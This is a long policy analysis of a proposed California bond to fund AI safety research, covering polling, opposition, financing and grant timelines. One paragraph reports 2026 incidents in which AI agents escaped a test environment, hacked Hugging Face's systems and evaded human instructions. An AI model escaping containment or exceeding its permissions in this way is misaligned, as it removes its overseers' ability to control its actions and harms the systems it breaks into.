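But research on a company's products can hurt it more than a tax. Suppose the state institute found in 2031 that one company's chatbot gave teenagers harmful advice in 8 percent of long conversations, while a competitor's did so in 1 percent. Lawyers for injured families would use the finding in court, legislators would cite it to support new rules, and hospitals and schools would cancel contracts.

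The free test results that might win over voters are also the part of the measure that companies would like least. Tests of open-weight models would probably worry Meta and other companies that release them, because anyone can examine such models without the developer's permission.

The industry is also divided. A company that thinks its models are safer than its competitors' might welcome public testing, and one that already accepts independent audits has less to fear from it. A smaller developer might worry that official test methods would become legal requirements that only the largest companies could afford to meet. Critics of California's vetoed 2024 bill raised a similar concern about its rules, and some investors would probably raise it again.

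AI companies are unlikely to run a large campaign against a bond that pays only for grants. They would probably lobby quietly over who sits on the board and whether the institute can name products in its reports. If the measure taxed AI companies or forced them to open their models to researchers, they would have something to lose, and a sponsor should expect them to spend tens of millions of dollars opposing it.

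Even a modest opposition campaign could hurt a measure's chances. Klaus and colleagues note that California voters tend to vote no when unsure, so opponents only have to create doubt. A single company could buy several weeks of advertisements for $10 million, the amount OpenAI reportedly pledged to the child-safety measure.

### What a sponsor from an AI company would cost

An AI company or its founders could easily pay for the campaign, but California requires ballot measure advertisements to name their largest donors, so voters would see "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" in the ads. Klaus and colleagues report that Californians think special interests have too much influence over initiatives and often look at the list of supporters before deciding how to vote. Opponents could say that some of the world's most valuable companies wanted taxpayers to pay for their safety testing. That would be partly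 true, because developers would otherwise have to do some of that work themselves.

Proposition 30 shows how damaging this can be. Lyft provided most of the money for the 2022 campaign to pass this tax on high incomes. The state was requiring Lyft's drivers to move to electric cars, and the measure's electric vehicle subsidies would have helped the company comply. Newsom appeared in advertisements that called the measure a corporate scheme to get public money. Support in the Public Policy Institute of California's polls fell from 55 percent in September to 41 percent in October, and the measure lost.

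Proposition 22, however, won easily even though its sponsors were openly protecting their own interests. Michelson also won despite his personal stake in the immunology bond. Neither campaign faced both a popular governor and well-funded opponents, as Lyft did. This suggests that voters will forgive a self-interested sponsor if few people with money or authority oppose the measure.

An AI safety campaign might not be able to count on that. It would have no patients to defend its sponsor, and a governor worried about the budget could repeat the argument Newsom used against Lyft. Criticism from other AI safety advocates would also hurt, as Common Sense found when it partnered with OpenAI.

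The campaign would probably do best with several donors, none giving more than about a third of the money, and with the largest coming from outside the AI industry. The measure could bar AI companies and their major investors from receiving grants or sitting on the institute's board. That would weaken the claim that the sponsors were buying a subsidy, but would also shut out some of the most experienced researchers. If only one AI company's founders were willing to pay, the campaign would do better to postpone the petition drive and look for partners, because opponents will describe the bond as that company's measure once the first donation becomes public.

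## Public opinion on AI risk, and what it says about a spending vote

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI, and more of them have called it a priority since AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026. These results are encouraging for an AI safety bond, but pollsters have asked almost entirely about rules for AI companies, which cost respondents nothing. In the closest poll question about spending, 46.5 percent of respondents supported federal funding for AI research in general. Support for a California measure can also fall by more than ten points during a campaign, so a bond that began at 60 percent could still lose.

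### Support for AI rules before the summer of 2026

Gallup asked a national sample of adults which of two goals the government should put first. Eighty percent chose keeping safety and data security rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's caution.

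Four polls from the first half of 2026 found similar majorities. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from a probability-based panel, whose members researchers select at random instead of accepting volunteers. Fox News (2026) hired a Democratic and a Republican polling firm to run its survey together. Verasight, a polling company, paid for the survey reported in its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

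The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) warrants more caution because the institute advocates a careful approach to AI and used online panels that anyone can volunteer to join.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | Before the 2026 incidents; U.S. adults | Keep AI safety and data security rules, or develop AI as quickly as possible | 80% rules, 9% speed |
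| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March 2026; 1,330 adults | Whether the government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount to regulate" AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| Fox News | 15 to 18 May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first | 80% public, 19% innovation |
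| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Verasight | 18 to 19 June 2026; 1,690 adults | Whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" | 89% support, 11% oppose |

Pollsters with different methods and sponsors got the same answer, so the direction of opinion is hard to doubt. In the Annenberg survey, 53 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats thought the government had done too little, so a bond campaign could reasonably look for supporters in both parties.

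*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if they let China overtake the United States, as opponents of regulation often argue they would.

In July 2023, 62 percent of voters were already mostly or somewhat concerned about AI and 21 percent were excited, according to an AI Policy Institute poll reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In June 2026, the institute's figures were 56 and 18 percent. The small fall means little because the institute used different panels in the two years, but voters had not become noticeably more worried after three years of rapid progress in AI.

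### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. At first neither company knew, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Other leading developers then disclosed cyberattacks by agents that seemed to have evaded human instructions. By mid-October, the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from around the world, had counted more than 260 cases that year in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

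Warnings from inside the industry added to the alarm. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for slower development and more oversight. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed news of the companies' calls.

In the same poll, 73 percent chose developing AI safely over staying ahead of the rest of the world. Fifty-five percent thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad. A week later, 64 percent of 2,140 adults told the AP-NORC Center, a polling group at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

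The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports another poll, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October with 2,545 adults. Asked about possible consequences of AI's growth, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. A campaign about hacking would therefore start with more than twice as many people who share its concern as a campaign about extinction.

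In Georgia, 61 percent of Republican likely voters and 82 percent of Democrats wanted the federal government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 percent of voters nationally wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

Yet the incidents seem to have changed people's priorities more than their opinions. Two-thirds of respondents to the October ABC poll said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Almost the same share had answered "too little" in the Annenberg survey months before the attacks. The questions differed slightly, but a large shift in opinion would probably still have been visible.

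Support for more regulation of AI rose from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the same period, the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on tripled.

| Month | Share naming AI among their top five issues |
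|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

Most of the increase came after the July attack. The incidents probably caused much of it, although the companies' warnings and the election campaign were also in the news.

By the time of a November 2028 vote, the urgency people feel about AI could have faded, as their concern about pandemics did. But underlying concern about AI has stayed high since at least 2023 without a major disaster. A bond campaign in a quiet year would probably face voters who still worry about AI but don't often think about it.

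### Question wording

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Support was lowest for national security tests of the most capable models and highest for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation, which few people want. The institute concedes that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question".

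The institute also asked voters whether they would ban a new data centre in their area, keeping the wording of the ban the same but changing the alternative. The ban drew 57 percent support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent when it was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and security requirements.

A bond would face the same effect. Voters may well support it if they think nobody would study AI safety otherwise, but they have an easy reason to vote no if they think the state could make AI companies pay for the research. Opponents could promote that view with a simple slogan like "make the companies pay."

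Leaving out a "not sure" option also raises support. In the Verasight survey, 89 percent favoured disclosing test results and 11 percent opposed it, which adds up to 100 percent. The AI Policy Institute, which let voters say they weren't sure, found 71 percent for mandatory safety testing before release and 13 percent against. These are different proposals, but some of the 16 percent who were unsure would probably have said yes if pressed. On a real ballot, people who aren't sure can leave the question blank or vote no.

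### Paying for research

None of these pollsters asked whether people would pay for AI safety research, through a bond or otherwise. The closest survey is *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how much they agreed with three statements about AI research.

| Statement | Agree at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| "Overall, I support research that involves artificial intelligence" | 61.2% |
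| The same, for industry funding of that research | About 52% |
| The same, for federal funding of that research | 46.5% |

Support was almost 15 points lower for federal funding than for the research itself, even though the statement didn't mention a cost. Of the respondents, 32.2 percent disagreed with federal funding and 21.3 percent took neither side. Only 6.8 percent strongly agreed, so few were enthusiasts likely to volunteer for a campaign.

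Support for safety research could be higher, because "research that involves artificial intelligence" includes work that makes AI more powerful. A person who worries about AI might refuse to fund that work but gladly pay to make AI safer. Eom and colleagues also ran their survey nine months before the Hugging Face attack.

On the other hand, the statement left out what makes a ballot measure difficult to sell. It didn't mention state debt, interest or other uses for the money, and respondents heard no opposing argument. People were also slightly more willing to have industry fund AI research than to have the federal government fund it, which an opponent of the bond would notice.

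The most useful evidence for a bond campaign is how much people trust independent experts. In the Gallup survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48 percent wanted the government to do it and 37 percent wanted each company to test its own. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48 percent chose independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent AI companies. University researchers with state grants are independent experts, so the bond would fund something people say they want.

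A respondent could want independent tests and still expect AI companies to pay for them, as companies do for outside audits of their accounts. The AI Policy Institute found that about two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans supported authorising a federal office to test AI. That office would need funding, so this result is slightly closer to a vote on spending, but the money would come from the federal budget rather than a state's.

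### Why should the state pay?

Annenberg asked whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence (AI)". Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent the states, and 33 percent weren't sure. If voters think the same way about research, many will wonder why Californians should pay for work that would benefit the whole country.

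The 15 percent figure understates support for a state role, because Annenberg asked people to choose one level of government to lead. When Fox News asked about each level separately, 39 percent of voters said states should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, compared with 51 percent for the federal government. In an AI Policy Institute poll, half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, another 20 percent would let them do so indefinitely, and only 16 percent would stop them altogether.

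Californians have little trust in either the state or the federal government to control AI. In TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), a survey of 1,400 Californians by a group that advocates stronger technology rules, 35 percent trusted the state government to control AI and 59 percent didn't. The figures for the federal government were 32 and 64 percent. The state's three-point lead in trust is too small to base a campaign on.

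A campaign could get around this by emphasizing universities rather than the state agency. It could also point out that the federal government has relied on companies' promises. In late September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. That argument would weaken if Congress funded AI safety research before 2028.

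### Californians' main worry is the cost of living

Californians name affordability and the cost of living as the most important issue facing the state, followed by housing, according to *Affordability Is the Top Issue on California's November Ballot* (Baldassare and Klaus, 2026). In *Californians and Their Economic Well-Being* (2025), a survey by the Public Policy Institute of California, most respondents called the economy the state's top issue. In April 2026, 55 percent of 500 California adults surveyed by DHM Research rated the state's economy as poor, according to *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff* (Sektnan, 2026).

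Even after the incidents, 61 percent of Americans put inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues, three times the share who named AI. A voter can worry about AI and still prefer to spend the $3 billion on housing.

Californians' worries about AI are often economic. In The Dallas Express' *California Poll* of 1,000 likely voters in February 2026, 63 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. Baldassare and Klaus cite a Carnegie California survey in which a majority feared that AI would worsen inequality. Research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control would do almost nothing about either problem. A campaign for research grants to computer scientists might therefore remind voters of job losses that the grants would do little to prevent.

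The same Carnegie California survey found that Californians considered AI policy important when they voted in the 2026 primary for governor. That shows interest in the subject, but those voters might want rules or help for displaced workers rather than research funding.

Economic worries don't automatically defeat a bond. Baldassare and Klaus report that majorities of likely voters wanted California to replace lost federal funding but would not pay higher taxes to do it. A bond suits people who want the funding without the taxes, because the state budget covers the cost gradually and nobody's tax bill visibly rises. The Los Angeles Times' *California voters deeply frustrated by length of November ballot* (2026) reported that in September 2026, 73 percent of likely voters expected bad economic times in the state the following year. Seven weeks later, voters approved $8.4 billion for immunology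 research, though they had the prospect of new treatments in return.

### How support changes before election day

Californians tend to vote no when unsure, so undecided voters usually hurt a measure. G. Cristina Mora, co-director of Berkeley's Institute of Governmental Studies, said in San Jose Inside's *Poll Reports Voter Support for CA Billionaire Tax Is Slipping* (2026) that new taxes tend to fail when they have less than 50 percent support close to an election, because undecided voters "likely break towards 'no'".

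Supporters can change their minds as well. Support for Proposition 30, the 2022 tax for electric vehicle subsidies, fell from 55 to 41 percent. Before the drop, 40 percent of likely voters already opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Survey*. Only about 5 percent were undecided, so about one in four supporters must have abandoned the measure.

Proposition 40, the billionaire tax on the November 2026 ballot, lost support more slowly. Baldassare and Klaus put support at 54 percent in early polling. The Public Policy Institute of California found 52 percent in favor in September and 52 percent of likely voters opposed in late October, according to KTVU's *PPIC poll provides insight into how Californians might vote*. Support was therefore at most 48 percent, down about six points or more since the summer.

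Newsom opposed both taxes, so his opposition alone doesn't explain why support for one fell so much faster. Campaign spending doesn't explain it well either. *Tax the rich?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Proposition 40 slipped only from 48 to 45 percent in Berkeley's polls during six weeks in which campaigns, mostly opponents, spent nearly $100 million. One possible reason is that voters already knew what they thought about taxing billionaires, while few had a settled view on subsidies for electric cars. Most voters would also have no settled view on AI safety research.

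Measured support for a ballot measure can differ by pollster. In September 2026, the Public Policy Institute of California found 52 percent support for Proposition 40, while Berkeley found 45 percent, with 13 percent undecided. Berkeley showed people the official title and summary along with the main backers and opponents. A campaign that relied only on the higher figure would have been too confident.

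The 35 percent pass rate for California initiatives since 1911 is a rougher guide. Measures that legislators refer to voters generally pass more often, partly because a bill that needs two-thirds of both houses usually has to win over some opponents first. Research bonds have done better than initiatives in general. In the seven California, Texas, New Jersey and Montana votes described earlier, three of the four initiatives and two of the three referrals passed. Seven votes are too few to show whether the route to the ballot makes a difference.

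### An estimate from a 60 percent opening poll

Suppose a poll in spring 2028 finds 60 percent of likely voters in favour of the illustrative $3 billion bond, 25 percent against and 15 percent undecided. Even if every undecided voter votes no, the bond passes unless more than one in six of its supporters change their minds.

The table applies the falls that Proposition 40 and Proposition 30 suffered to several starting points. It assumes that all undecided voters vote no.

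| Opening support | After a fall of 6 points, like Proposition 40 | After a fall of 14 points, like Proposition 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49% | 41% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% |
| 65% | 59% | 51% |

A bond that starts with 60 percent support would pass after an ordinary campaign but fail after a disastrous one. If the chance of a disastrous campaign were one in four, the bond would pass about three times in four. A bond that starts at 55 percent would lose narrowly even after an ordinary campaign. Both examples are tax measures that a popular governor opposed, so a bond with little organised opposition could lose less support than either did.

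It isn't clear that an AI safety bond would start at 60 percent, though. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 59 percent of those who took a side supported federal funding for AI research, so a poll that accepted only yes or no might get a figure close to 60. But if everyone who took neither side voted no, support would be 46.5 percent, and the measure would fail even without a campaign against it.

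### Two readings of the polls

An optimist would say that the public already agrees with the main argument for the bond. Concern about AI crosses party lines and has lasted for years, people trust independent experts more than anyone else to check AI systems, and few measures begin with so much agreement about the problem. The campaign would only have to explain that the bond pays for those experts. Voters also approved research spending in 2026 by passing Proposition 38, even though the ballot had 14 measures and nearly 80 percent of likely voters were frustrated by its length.

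Support in these polls may not carry over to a spending vote, because nearly all respondents were asked to approve duties for OpenAI or Google, which is easier than taking on the burden themselves. The respondents who supported those duties most strongly might be the least willing to have the state borrow money for work they think the companies should do. The share of the public who name AI as a priority has risen quickly but is still a fifth, and most of that fifth may want Congress to act rather than their state.

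The sceptic's reading fits the evidence somewhat better, because the one survey that separated approving of AI research from paying for it found a large difference between the two. But that survey didn't cover safety, so its result isn't enough reason to give up on a $3 billion programme or to spend $10 million on signatures.

A sponsor could get a much better answer from a poll of 2,000 likely California voters in early 2027. Half would read a draft ballot summary stating that the bond would cost the state about $180 million a year for 25 years and naming the likely backers. The other half would read the same summary followed by the argument that AI companies should pay for their own safety research. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference in support of more than about four and a half points would be unlikely to be chance.

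If support were around 60 percent in the first group and still above 50 percent in the second, the petition drive would be a reasonable gamble. If the argument about the companies cut support to 45 percent, the sponsor would know before filing that public concern about AI doesn't produce majority support for funding safety research this way.

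## Bonds, taxes and fees: raising the money and getting it to researchers in time

A $3 billion bond for AI safety research would cost California roughly $180 million to $215 million a year for about 20 years. Judging by the November 2026 results, voters would accept a bond more readily than a new tax, and a fee on AI companies at the rates in Alexander Oldham's initiative would raise much less. None of these sources would provide money quickly. CIRM made its first grants 17 months after the 2004 vote and sold its first large issue of bonds almost three years after the vote. If an AI safety measure passed in November 2028 and followed the same timetable, researchers would get their first grants in April 2030.

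### What the state would repay

The $8.4 billion immunology bond will cost the state $500 million to $600 million a year for about 20 years, according to *Proposition 38* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of the General Fund, the account that pays for most state services. The illustrative bond is 36 percent as large, so on the same terms it would cost $180 million to $215 million a year, about nine cents of every $100 in the General Fund, and $3.6 billion to $4.3 billion in total.

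Other official estimates imply a higher total. The state's earlier figure for the immunology bond, $500 million a year for 25 years, would bring the cost of a $3 billion bond to about $4.5 billion. The California Legislature's committee analysis of the science bond, *SB 895 (Wiener)* (2026), put principal and interest at about $21.5 billion when the bond was set at $12 billion. At that ratio, a $3 billion bond would cost $5.4 billion to repay. The total depends mostly on the interest rate and the repayment period, and nobody knows either for bonds sold in the 2030s.

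These totals overstate the burden because inflation reduces the real value of later payments. The Legislative Analyst expects the immunology bond to cost about 10 percent more, after inflation, than paying cash. For the illustrative measure, the extra cost would be about $300 million, equal to one year of grants.

The state's annual repayments would also take years to reach their full size. If it sold $300 million in bonds each year and repaid each batch over two decades, its payments would be about $20 million in the first year and would reach the full amount only after the tenth sale.

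Supporters of the immunology bond could tell voters that the state's 10 percent share of revenue from the research might cover some of the cost. Drugs suit revenue sharing because a patent stops competitors from selling the same medicine, so one success can earn billions. But the Legislative Analyst warned that it could take decades to offset the cost, and an opponent wrote in the California Secretary of State's voter guide that the claim that the bond would pay for itself was "speculative."

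An AI safety institute would have a few products to sell, such as software that monitors an AI agent on a hospital's network and stops it when it exceeds its permissions. But a 10 percent share of grant recipients' earnings would cover $180 million a year only if they earned $1.8 billion a year, and safety methods do the most good when anyone can copy them for free.

The research might save the state money in other ways, for example by preventing an attack on its computer systems. The Legislative Analyst couldn't say whether even new medical treatments would raise or lower the state's health spending, so it would be unlikely to credit an AI bond with savings from preventing attacks.

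### Two tax votes in November 2026

Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026 a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth, with 90 percent of the money going to health care. Voters rejected it by 52.9 to 47.1 percent in the 9 November count, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

Estimates of how much the tax would raise varied widely. The union that sponsored it expected $100 billion. The Legislative Analyst expected tens of billions over several years, followed by a possible loss of up to $1 billion a year in income tax. A Stanford study cited in CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* found that billionaires who had already left had taken about 30 percent of the taxable wealth with them, and that the tax might raise only $30 billion.

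Campaigns spent more than $400 million on Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, and two rival measures, with over 90 percent of the money going against the tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax rejected on concern squeezing California’s ultra-rich would harm the economy* (2026). CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million, three times the $33.5 million that the whole yes campaign raised.

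On the same day, voters approved Proposition 3, which made permanent the higher income tax rates on top earners that voters first approved in 2012 and that would have expired in 2031. An early count in KCLU's *California gives props a thumbs up...or down* showed 58.7 percent in favour. In the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple California ballot measures remain undecided as vote tally continues* (2026), the pollster Mark Baldassare said most Californians in his survey wanted to tax the wealthy, and the article described Proposition 3 as a more palatable way to do it. The measure kept the rates top earners already paid, and the money went to schools.

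A tax for AI safety research would have neither advantage. It would most likely be a small surcharge on high incomes, like the one in the pandemic measure. Based on the state's revenue estimates for that tax, a surcharge of 0.15 to 0.45 percent on income above $5 million would raise $300 million a year. Someone earning $10 million would pay between $7,500 and $22,500. Few people would spend $100 million to avoid that, so the opposition would probably be much smaller than it was to Proposition 40. But the union plans to bring its wealth tax back in 2028, and voters might see the two taxes as the same idea.

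A tax on AI wealth is now much harder to pass. Proposition 42, which won with just over 51 percent, bans new taxes on personal property, including business interests, digital assets and intellectual property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026). The ban would cover a yearly tax on founders' shares in AI companies, and probably a tax on the value of a trained model. The measure also prohibits retroactive taxes except in a state-declared emergency, so a tax passed in November 2028 probably couldn't reach money that founders made by selling shares earlier that year. A sponsor of either tax would first have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42.

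Bonds did better, with voters approving all three bond measures on the ballot, a total of $44.65 billion for housing, home loans and immunology. Baldassare attributed the support for the two housing measures partly to a preference for "bonds, not taxes". Housing is a much more popular cause than computer science, but nothing in the results suggests that voters were tired of borrowing.

### A fee on AI companies

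Oldham's initiative 25-0034, which he withdrew in February 2026, shows how a fee could work. Each company would have paid a registration fee that rose with its revenue in California, then a yearly assessment of up to 0.5 percent of that revenue. For some companies, the assessment would instead have depended on their AI research spending in the state. The money could have paid only for Oldham's proposed regulator, which the Legislative Analyst's Office expected to cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

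At that rate, a fee could support a regulator but not a large research programme. An AI company with $50 billion in annual worldwide revenue, a tenth of it from Californians, would owe at most $25 million a year. Three such companies would owe at most $75 million, a quarter of what the illustrative measure would spend. To cover all of it, they would have to pay 2 percent of their California revenue.

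The definitions would also have let some companies avoid the fee. Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) applied only to companies that did their main frontier research in California or had at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. A company could have moved this work to Seattle, kept selling to Californians and paid nothing. The act also excluded open-weight models released under an unrestricted licence, so a company with no other models would have been exempt.

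Drafters could close the first gap by charging any large AI company that sells to Californians, wherever its staff work. But the more a fee raises, and the further its spending strays from regulation, the more easily a company can argue in court that the fee is really a tax. The surcharge on audit fees that Newsom's panel recommended would raise the same kind of question, since it would pay for public computing rather than audits.

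### What happens in an AI boom or crash

California's budget already depends heavily on AI. An August 2026 report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a projected deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

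The surplus may not last. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's fiscal adviser, warned in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) that it was not safe to bet on AI-fuelled exuberance continuing. It thought recent income tax gains came from an overheated stock market. The governor's staff expected the gains to continue, and their revenue estimate for three budget years was almost $30 billion higher, according to the analysis reposted by YubaNet. The difference between the two estimates is about ten times the size of the illustrative bond.

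A tax on high incomes would expose the research budget to the same risk. Proposition 3 will raise about $5 billion in a weak year and $15 billion in a strong one, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 3* (2026), because so much of the taxed income comes from the stock market. The table applies that range to a surcharge designed to raise $300 million in a middling year. For the fee, it uses the three hypothetical companies above and assumes that their revenue doubles or halves.

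| Source | Yearly money for grants in a boom | Yearly money for grants in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion bond | $300 million | $300 million |
| Surcharge on high incomes | $450 million | $150 million |
| Fee of 0.5 percent on three companies | $150 million | $37.5 million |

The fee is attractive because the research budget would grow as people used AI more. But a laboratory that hired doctoral students in a boom would have to let some go in a crash, unless the measure required the institute to build up a reserve first.

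Bond money would hold steady in a crash and would go further, because laid-off AI researchers would be cheaper to hire. The risk would shift to the rest of the budget, since the state would still owe up to $215 million a year after its income tax revenue fell. Schools and health programmes would have to absorb the difference. Nine cents in every $100 would be a small burden even then, though opponents could fairly point out that it would come on top of the $44.65 billion that voters authorised in 2026.

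A bond is therefore better than a tax or a fee for funding a ten-year research programme. Its main weakness is the delay between the vote and the first bond sale.

### CIRM's first three years

After the November 2004 vote, CIRM's board held an organising meeting in December and hired its first staff in January 2005. It invited applications for training grants in May and approved the first awards in September, ten months after the vote. By then, opponents had filed lawsuits that prevented the state from selling the bonds, so CIRM had no money to pay the awards.

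The institute borrowed instead. In April 2006 it paid $12.1 million to 16 institutions to train 169 students, postdoctoral researchers and clinicians (CIRM, 2006). It invited its first research proposals in the second half of 2006, about two years after the vote. The courts resolved the lawsuits in its favour in May 2007, and that October the state sold $250 million of bonds in the first public sale (The Scientist, *Calif. stem cell agency back on track?*).

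The dates in the table come mostly from CIRM's *A Brief History, Current Status Report And Options for Next steps* (2010). The last column shows what the dates would be if the same intervals followed a vote in November 2028.

| Step | CIRM | Months after the vote | AI safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | November 2004 | 0 | November 2028 |
| First call for applications | May 2005 | 6 | May 2029 |
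| Board approves first awards | September 2005 | 10 | September 2029 |
| First grants paid, with borrowed money | April 2006 | 17 | April 2030 |
| Courts settle the lawsuits | May 2007 | 30 | May 2031 |
| First large bond sale | October 2007 | 35 | October 2031 |

Funding remained slow after that. Almost six years after the vote, CIRM had awarded $1.07 billion and paid out about half of it. That is less than two years of spending under the illustrative measure.

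An AI safety bond might avoid the lawsuits, since testing language models doesn't raise the religious objections that embryo research does. But CPRIT faced no fight over embryos and still started more slowly than CIRM, making its first awards at least 22 months after the Texas vote. A new agency has to find an office, appoint reviewers and write conflict-of-interest rules before it can responsibly give out public money.

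### What a delay would cost

Whether 17 months matters depends on how fast AI is changing, and informed people disagree about that by decades.

Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), said the length of task that leading systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 19 times longer between the vote and the first grant. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, eight months before Californians could vote on an AI safety initiative. Both companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and growth that fast usually slows eventually.

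The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey's demanding definition required AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

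On the slow forecast, a grant programme that ran from 2030 to 2040 would finish a decade before the most capable systems arrived, so a late start would do little harm and might even help. John Simpson, who monitored CIRM for a consumer group, called the lawsuits "a blessing in disguise" because they gave the institute two and a half years to set up its procedures.

If the fast forecast is right, the first grants could fund studies of systems that developers had already replaced. A call for proposals written in May 2029 would describe that spring's models, and recipients would start work on its questions almost a year later, in April 2030. By then, developers might also have made basic design decisions that research could have influenced in 2027.

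Suppose, as a rough model, that AI safety research loses half its value with each year of delay. Then $300 million spent in mid-2030 would be worth the same as $37.5 million spent in mid-2027, and a modest appropriation from the legislature now would be worth more than a large bond later. If the research loses only 5 percent of its value a year, the 2030 money would be worth $257 million, and the bond would be far better. The actual loss is probably between the two, but the case for a ballot measure weakens quickly as the annual loss rises.

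Grants for people and equipment would stay useful longest. A doctoral student who learns to inspect a model's internal activity can apply much of that skill to the next model, as long as developers keep building similar systems. CIRM's first awards were all for training, to prepare a new generation of stem cell researchers. An AI safety institute would also have reason to start with training, both to prepare new researchers and because other grants might go out of date.

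### Ways to shorten the wait

CIRM used two kinds of bridge loan. The first was bond anticipation notes, short-term loans that the state repays when it sells the bonds. Six philanthropic organisations bought $14 million of them. The state capped the interest at 5 percent and authorised up to $200 million of notes, according to California Healthline's *Bond Anticipation Notes Approved for Stem Cell Institute*. If the state had lost in court, the buyers would not have got their money back.

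Buying the notes would suit AI safety donors, who already fund the same kind of research and could treat any loss as another gift. If they bought $50 million worth, Klein's target in 2006, the institute could pay for about 30 grants of CPRIT's average size before the first bond sale.

The second was a $150 million loan from the state's general revenue, which Governor Schwarzenegger arranged. It was much larger, but it depended on a governor who had endorsed the measure. The drafters of an AI safety measure could avoid relying on a supportive governor by writing the loan into the text. Oldham's initiative would have let the state controller advance up to $10 million to set up the initiative's commission, which would have repaid it with interest within three years of collecting its first assessments. An advance of $100 million, repaid from the first bond sale, would cover four months of the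 illustrative measure's grants.

Fee revenue could arrive earlier than bond money because it needs no bond sale. But an agency would first have to decide which companies owed the fee and how much of their revenue came from California, and Oldham's text let companies challenge some of the key definitions in court. Combining a fee with a bond could slow both down. Companies that owed the fee would have a reason to attack the whole measure, and CIRM's experience shows that a lawsuit can stop bond sales long before a judge rules on it.

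Oldham's text had one idea worth copying, temporary definitions that would have applied for up to 150 days while the commission wrote permanent ones. CIRM similarly adopted, temporarily, the National Academy of Sciences' standards for embryonic stem cell research. An AI safety measure could let its institute use a federal grant agency's rules on conflicts of interest and financial reporting during its first year.

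The measure should also avoid fixing the size of the review panel. Proposition 71 assigned scientific scoring to a group with only 15 scientist members, who could review about 60 applications per round, one round at a time. CIRM had to recruit a pool of 136 members and alternates, and it limited how many applications each university could submit, which kept out some junior scientists. The illustrative measure would make about 180 grants a year. If one application in four succeeded, reviewers would have 720 applications a year to review, or 12 rounds of 60.

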